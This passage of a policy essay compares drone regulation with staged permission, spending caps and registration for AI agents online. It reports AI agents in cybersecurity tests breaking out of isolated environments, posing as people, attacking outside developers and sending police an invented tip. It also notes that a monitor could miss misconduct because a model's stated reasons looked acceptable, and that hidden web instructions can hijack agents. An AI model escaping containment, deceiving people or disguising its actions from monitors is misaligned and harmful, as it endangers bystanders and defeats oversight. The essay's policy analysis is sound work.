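Monitoring can supplement the limits. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5 would have flagged the behaviour immediately. But Järviniemi and colleagues point out that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, a monitor that reviewed records afterwards would probably have missed the problem, because the model's stated reasons made its actions look acceptable. A block on creating accounts applies whatever reasons the model gives.

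Limits of this kind restrict even an agent that lies, which an agent ID cannot do if the agent decides whether to present it. But a dishonest operator can leave the limits out. If someone deliberately sent an agent to attack a project, the maintainers would have only the website's checks and their own review of the code to protect them. Police face the same problem with drones that do not broadcast. In July, an honest operator was running a dishonest agent, so the operator's own network was the best place to stop the attack.

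AISI could have observed the same behaviour without involving strangers by using a simulated GitHub with no connection to the real one, as it did in later experiments. Such a simulation serves much the same purpose as a drone test site, except that it has no bystanders.

Closed environments can fail, though. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the OpenAI models behind the attack on Hugging Face first broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. In Anthropic's own incidents, a configuration error gave the tests internet access they were not supposed to have, and Claude entered outside organisations' real systems after being told that everything was simulated. An operator therefore has to check that the environment is isolated and limit the damage if the isolation fails.

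AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and changed how it designed them, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These changes solve the problem for testing, but an agent that does useful work online eventually needs access to real websites. Limits on what it can reach then have to contain it, as the closed environment did during testing.

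OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, four days before AISI's agents began misbehaving. The disclosure did not prevent AISI's incident, but AISI had little time to react, and its agents had permission to use the internet, whereas OpenAI's had broken out of isolation. The disclosure did prompt Anthropic to search its own records, where it found its first three incidents. AISI then reported its own case within a week of discovering it and later scanned about 40,000 past test records, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

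These disclosures helped other organisations look for similar failures, but an operator can report only what it has noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, that the company did not find until August because its first search missed some records. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity. In a separate case, during a test, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

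A legal duty to report would therefore need to require operators to keep and search records of what their agents do. Otherwise an operator could comply by never looking for anything to report. Somebody would also have to read the reports. The FAA often failed to read those from its first drone operators.

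## What carries over from airspace to the internet

The five questions about entry, disclosure, limits, evidence and penalties give these answers for the main cases.

| Case | Who grants entry | What the newcomer discloses | First limits | Evidence that widens them | What happens to rule-breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones in the US | FAA | Owner's details to the FAA; serial number and position to anyone nearby | Under 55 pounds, up to 400 feet, by day, in sight | Waiver files, which the FAA has barely analysed | Mostly letters, some fines |
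| Europe's specific category | National authority | Risk assessment | Set by the risk on the ground and in the air | Whatever the operator submits with its application | In U-space, a provider can cancel a flight's approval |
| North Texas deliveries | FAA, with private services | Flight plans, to competitors' services | One area, up to 400 feet | FAA observation, but no published conflict rates | No flying without sharing plans |
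| Proposed Part 108 | FAA | Fleet, flying area, flight hours, failures | For a delivery permit, 100 drones of up to 55 pounds | A certificate lifts the caps; a good record does not | Loss of permission, if inspectors notice |
| Signed web requests | Each site owner or its intermediary | Web address of the agent service's key | Each site owner's choice | Each site owner's own records | A block, which a new domain evades |
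| Amazon v. Perplexity | Amazon | Amazon demanded a name; Perplexity refused | No agents in customers' accounts | None that Perplexity could offer | Technical blocks; an injunction that fell on appeal |
| Utah's prescribing pilot | State officials | Safety protocol, monthly reports, incidents | A few creams and gels; a physician approves each prescription | Agreement with physicians, no missed hard stops | Return to full review, or the end of the agreement |
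| Access to Claude | Anthropic | An application, for the less restricted model | Strong safeguards for everyone else | Anthropic's own judgement | Anthropic decides alone |
| July 2026 UK test | AISI, for its own agent | Nothing; the agent posed as a person | Instructions, but open internet access | None | AISI stopped the runs |

The rules for small drones and Utah's pilot program both have stages that an operator can move through, and in both cases a public authority can refuse everyone. Amazon can also refuse everyone within its own store. Unlike Amazon, the FAA and Utah tell applicants what would change the decision, although the FAA has often been unclear about it. A refusal can only serve as a first stage if applicants have this information, because they need to know what to prove next.

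Disclosure carries over to the internet only where agents gain access by identifying themselves, and Amazon did not offer them access. Fixed limits on what an agent may do, such as Utah's short drug list, carry over more easily.

The FAA's handling of evidence is the part of the aviation model least worth copying. The agency collected reports that it did not read, and under Part 108 a good record would have no effect on the caps. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish "model deployment cards", perhaps every quarter, with figures on misuse, successful attempts to get past safeguards, and agents' attempts to escape. Companies already hold most of this data. The cards would also need to include the number of tasks completed, for the same reason that drone operators should report flight hours.

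*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes a bill that would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, modelled on the one airlines and pilots use. The system would help most with operators like AISI, which search their records and report what they find.

### Agents that copy themselves

A drone is one object with one serial number, but an agent can start copies of itself at almost no cost, and those copies may be gone before anyone asks about them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household that asks an agent to speed up its internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies, which consult agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company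 admits to running the agent that authorised a routing change.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reports that in the July attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 carried out the attack. If each attacking agent had carried its own identifier, investigators would have had about 700 identifiers for a single operator's agents.

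The best reply is to register operators instead of instances. Part 108 would do this for drones by giving a company a permit and capping its fleet. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026, takes the same approach to agents that act for consumers. Under its June discussion draft (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026), companies offering such agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC could deregister a company for its agents' violations.

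Limits would then have to apply to all of an operator's agents combined. If each copy of an agent may spend $50 and the operator starts 500 copies, the operator can spend $25,000. A daily limit for the whole operator stays the same however many copies it runs.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that registering operators is enough. They call the link between an agent's action and a responsible human "thin" identity. An agent that works for months with little supervision may do harm that its owner could not have prevented, so they want the law to be able to penalise the agent itself. Courts would then need "thick" identity to tell one agent from another. This may matter one day for very independent agents, but it matters less for staged permission, because suspending an operator's access can stop all copies of an agent at once, whether or not anyone can tell them apart.

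Some agents may have no operator, for instance because the person who set them up has died. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, by Cowen and Pearson, proposes that such agents hold money they could lose. James Broughel explains in a commentary on the essay that the pressure would come from companies that sell computing power or move money, because they would be liable for dealing with an unregistered agent. Ports can treat a ship without a flag in much the same way. An agent with stolen passwords or private hardware could still avoid those companies. Broughel replies that banks' identity checks also miss people with forged papers, yet nobody abandons the checks because of it. He is right about agents that need ordinary services, which is probably most of them.

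### No online equivalent of weight

A drone's weight and speed limit the damage it can do by falling, whatever made it fall. Online harm has no agreed unit. One line of malicious code in a popular software project can do more damage than a million page requests.

Regulators could instead limit an agent's money, access rights and request rate. An agent with a $100 prepaid card can't spend more than $100 from it, whether the agent misunderstood its user or obeyed a hidden instruction on a web page. An agent that can read a calendar but not change it can't delete a meeting. A cap on requests keeps an agent from overloading a site. As with weight, someone else can enforce these limits without knowing why the agent acts as it does.

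Spending caps don't prevent some harms. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer that sets up a shopping agent to favour shops that share their revenue with the developer. Every order would be within the cap, but the user would still get a bad deal. Warner's draft deals with this through a separate duty not to benefit at the user's expense.

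Limiting what each agent can spend also doesn't prevent large total losses. If a hidden instruction on a popular shopping site tricked a million agents with $50 limits, the loss could reach $50 million without any agent exceeding its limit. Drones can share a weakness too, as the two that hit the same crane in Arizona probably did, but no operator flies a million of them at once.

Chan and colleagues suggest containing such failures by giving agents a separate channel, which a site owner could close during an attack while people continue to use the ordinary site. A faster and simpler channel would also give agents a reason to identify themselves. In 2025 agents still had trouble with pages designed for people, which would have made the channel more attractive. That advantage is disappearing, since agents now fill in forms and reach checkouts in ordinary browsers. Site owners will have to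 offer other benefits, such as higher request limits.

Unlike crashes, some online mistakes can be reversed. A shop can refund an order, for example. Chan and colleagues want systems for "rollbacks", which would void or undo an agent's actions. Staged permission could therefore start with reversible actions. Publishing code or sending messages would come later, because other people may copy the code or act on the message before anyone notices a mistake. For agents that publish code or send messages, a spending cap is almost irrelevant, and the safeguards are access rights and human review.

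### Private gates and national borders

One agency controls entry to US airspace, but no national regulator can supervise everything agents do online. Thousands of companies control their own sites, and a single purchase can involve several countries, as when a customer in France uses an agent hosted in Ireland to buy from a shop in Ohio.

However, a regulator could supervise how the largest online services admit agents. Warner's draft covers those with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. They would have to let users delegate tasks to registered agents through an interface offered on fair terms. A service could set security standards, which the FTC would publish, and charge reasonable fees for heavy use. If it refused an agent, it would have to report its reasons to the FTC and give the agent's provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider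 could appeal, and the FTC could overturn an arbitrary refusal.

Perplexity had no such procedure when Amazon refused its agent. The rules would also work across borders to some extent, because the duty to admit or refuse falls on the platform, wherever the agent's servers are. Owners of small sites could still refuse agents without explanation.

The bill has several weaknesses. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it does not cover agents that control the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Comet does. It also leaves open who pays if a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that costs far more than expected. The June draft would let the FTC accept a provider's own statement that it complies, with an evaluation up to 180 days later, much as the FAA used to take applicants at their word in its early approvals.

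The draft bill also does not admit agents in stages. It would give a registered agent a right of entry, with the same access as its user from the start, although the FTC could narrow what agents may do in particular commercial settings. In July the bill was before the Senate's commerce committee.

### Rules that take years and models that last months

Ryan reported that the FAA's Part 108 rule was still under review 14 years after Congress told the agency to integrate drones. Anthropic's Mythos, by contrast, went through four versions between April and November 2026. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5, so a rule based on the behaviour of either version would soon have been out of date.

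A rule can avoid this problem if it doesn't depend on which model an agent uses. For example, it can define who is responsible for the agent, how much money the agent may spend and what the operator must report. A $50 limit works the same way for a new model as for an old one, but at least some of the evidence has to be gathered again when the model changes.

Evidence also builds up much faster online. An agent service with 100,000 customers could complete more purchases in a day than the number of flights the FAA's BEYOND programme logged in about five years. Much of the delay in aviation came from writing rules and deciding applications, and a regulator could avoid some of that delay by publishing its thresholds in advance.

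Getting the first rules in place would still be slow. Warner's draft gives the FTC a year to write its regulations and the government's standards institute 180 days to identify or develop technical standards. Regulators can also miss such deadlines, as the FAA did with Part 108.

### When people have to prove that they are human

Part 108's right-of-way rule would push some pilots to buy transmitters because other people had started flying drones. Similarly, if some agents imitate people online, site owners who want to tell them apart may start asking people to prove they are human.

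Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe how someone could prove that they are a person without revealing which person they are. Suppose a state offers one credential to everyone with a tax number:

1. A woman gets the credential and keeps it on her phone.
2. She joins an online forum. Her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving one fact without revealing anything else. The forum learns that she holds a valid credential, and receives a pseudonym that works only there.
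3. She joins a dating site, which receives a different pseudonym. The two sites cannot use the credential to link her accounts, even if they compare records with the state.
4. If the forum bans her, she can't return with a new account, because her credential would produce the same pseudonym.

The scheme relies on AI being unable to appear in person or break strong cryptography, as was the case in 2024. It would not show who is typing, so the woman could let an agent use her forum account, but she would still have only one. Anyone who wanted more would have to buy or steal other people's credentials.

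A credential could also show that a real person stands behind an agent. A marketplace could check this for a shopping agent, and suspend the person's right to use agents if the agent cheats. Adler and colleagues expect honest users to show their credentials willingly, which would make agents without one look suspicious. But nobody could use the credential to find the person and sue them. Hadfield and colleagues' pseudonyms would allow that because a registry can trace them, but they would also increase surveillance.

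The burden on people could be heavy. About 850 million people had no official identity document in 2024, according to Adler and colleagues, and refugees in particular might struggle to get a credential. A hostile government could withhold credentials from dissidents. People who doubted that the credential was anonymous might speak less freely, and readers might dismiss anyone who posted without one.

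Pilots' groups argue that drone operators should pay because they are the newcomers. The same principle is fair online, but it is harder to apply because the agents that cause trouble are unlabeled. Site owners can at least limit how often they ask people to prove that they are real people. Nobody should have to do so just to read a page. Requiring proof is easier to justify where one person could gain by pretending to be many, as with public consultations, free trials and concert tickets.

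### Companies, certificates and payment cards

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) starts from company law rather than aviation and proposes three tiers of registration for agents. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would make it a legal object with defined attributes and offer legal protections, including limited liability, as an incentive to join. Full registration would require a surety bond, which guarantees that money will be available for claims, and an agreed way to settle disputes. The registry would run on a blockchain, a shared database that no single organisation controls.

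Werbach would offer operators limited liability in return for disclosure, while many websites offer them nothing for it. But limited liability can leave victims unpaid. If an agent with a $10,000 bond caused $1 million of damage, victims could be short $990,000 unless a court allowed them to pursue the owner. Courts can do this with companies, and Werbach would keep that power as a backstop.

He expects registration to give insurers the information they need, and the resulting insurance market to sustain the system without a government mandate. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that insurers have mostly not priced the risk from AI agents, and that some are excluding it. Registration could help insurers price it, but the first operators would need cover before there was much data. Arbel and colleagues also think that voluntary adoption will not be enough. They propose the "A-corp",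 a company that humans own and AIs run, in which every official action carries a digital certificate. Fortune (2026) published the case for a similar "artificial intelligence company" in Delaware. Hadfield and colleagues warn that owners could use such companies to evade liability, and note that existing law may be able to hold people responsible without creating these companies.

None of these corporate models tests whether an agent is safe. An operator would reach Werbach's top tier by posting a bond, whereas under staged permission it would need an operating record. The two requirements could work together, with the bond paying for harm that was not foreseeable from the record.

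Web certificates are a more modest model. A certificate shows that a website's operator controls its domain, and browsers warn users about sites without a secure connection. The system spread across borders without an international regulator because a few browser makers could put pressure on every site. But a fraudulent shop can own its domain and get a certificate. Certificates can therefore help identify agents, as signed requests already do, but they don't justify giving an agent broader permissions.

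Payment-card networks come closest to the FAA's position, since one company's refusal can keep an agent from paying at shops in many countries. Visa (2025) announced a system for recognising approved agents that October. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that shops verify an approved agent's signature using the same web standard as Web Bot Auth. To register, a company gives Visa its legal name, website and location, along with a tax number or details of the bank that handles its card payments. With Visa's approval at each step, the company then develops its system and goes through certification, both on test data, before it starts making real payments.

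These are stages, but they all come before the agent spends any real money. Visa's public instructions for developers don't include a spending cap that rises with a good record or a list of grounds for suspension. A card network also has no control over agents that write code or post messages.

Private gatekeepers can be effective. Broughel credits a handful of email providers with bringing spam under control. But he also points to Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department pressed banks from 2013 to drop lawful businesses such as payday lenders. He proposes basing such enforcement on public law and aiming it at conduct that nobody defends. This approach would suit purchasing agents. A card network would run the checks, and a public agency would set the thresholds and hear appeals.

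### An illustrative regime for a purchasing agent

The following three-stage regime is an illustration with invented figures. A card network runs it under rules set by the FTC. A "serious error" is an order that the user did not ask for or that costs more than the user allowed.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Verified company name and tax number; a signature on every order | The same, plus an identifier for each instance | The same, plus outside audits of its records |
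| Who approves orders | The user | The agent | The agent |
| Cap per order | $50 | $50 | $500 |
| Daily cap for all the operator's agents | $25,000 | $250,000 | $2.5 million |
| Bond | None | $250,000 | $2.5 million |
| Evidence for promotion | 60 days and 10,000 orders, with at most four serious errors | 60 days and 100,000 orders, with at most four serious errors | Not applicable |
| Grounds for suspension | False registration details or unsigned orders | The same, plus an undeclared change of model or a sudden rise in disputes | The same, plus failure to report a serious error within 24 hours |

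Four errors in 10,000 orders give a 95% upper bound of just under 0.1% on the error rate, and four in 100,000 give just under 0.01%. The second threshold is ten times stricter because the orders in Stage 3 can be ten times larger. An operator at its daily cap could place enough $50 orders in 20 days, but the wait is 60 days because customers may not notice a wrong charge until they get a monthly statement.

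**An honest operator.** A small company's agent buys household goods. In its first 60 days it places 12,000 orders and makes three serious errors, including ordering 12 packs of batteries instead of 12 batteries. The company posts its bond and moves to Stage 2. A month later it tells the network that it wants to switch to a newer AI model. The company goes back to Stage 1 until the new model has handled a set of old orders correctly in a test shop and placed 3,000 real orders without a serious error. The real orders take six days at 500 a day. The company loses some business, but it can update its agent a few times a year without starting over.

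Another company in Stage 2 carelessly changes its model without telling anyone. The new model follows instructions hidden on a shop's website and starts buying gift cards. The agents can spend at most $250,000 a day, so the bond covers the first day's losses. If the network takes three days to notice, losses could reach $750,000, and customers, banks or the company would have to cover the other $500,000. The network therefore watches for unusual orders itself instead of waiting for the company to report them. If only some copies have gone wrong, the network can use their identifiers to block them and leave the rest running.

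A fraudster registers a shell company and tries to build a good record by placing thousands of one-cent orders at a shop he also owns. To prevent this, the network counts only orders of ordinary size between unrelated customers and shops. If he reaches Stage 2 anyway, he can steal up to $250,000 in a day but forfeits a bond of the same amount. He profits only if he can keep stealing for a second day or if he bought the bond with stolen money.

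A fraudster would probably do better not to register. He could give an agent stolen card numbers and have it shop through an ordinary browser, where it would face only the fraud checks that already apply to people. He could also use cryptocurrency, which has no built-in identity checks and no way to reverse a payment. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies train their agents to refuse cryptocurrency transactions unless a human explicitly asks for them, but the fraudster would be a human explicitly asking.
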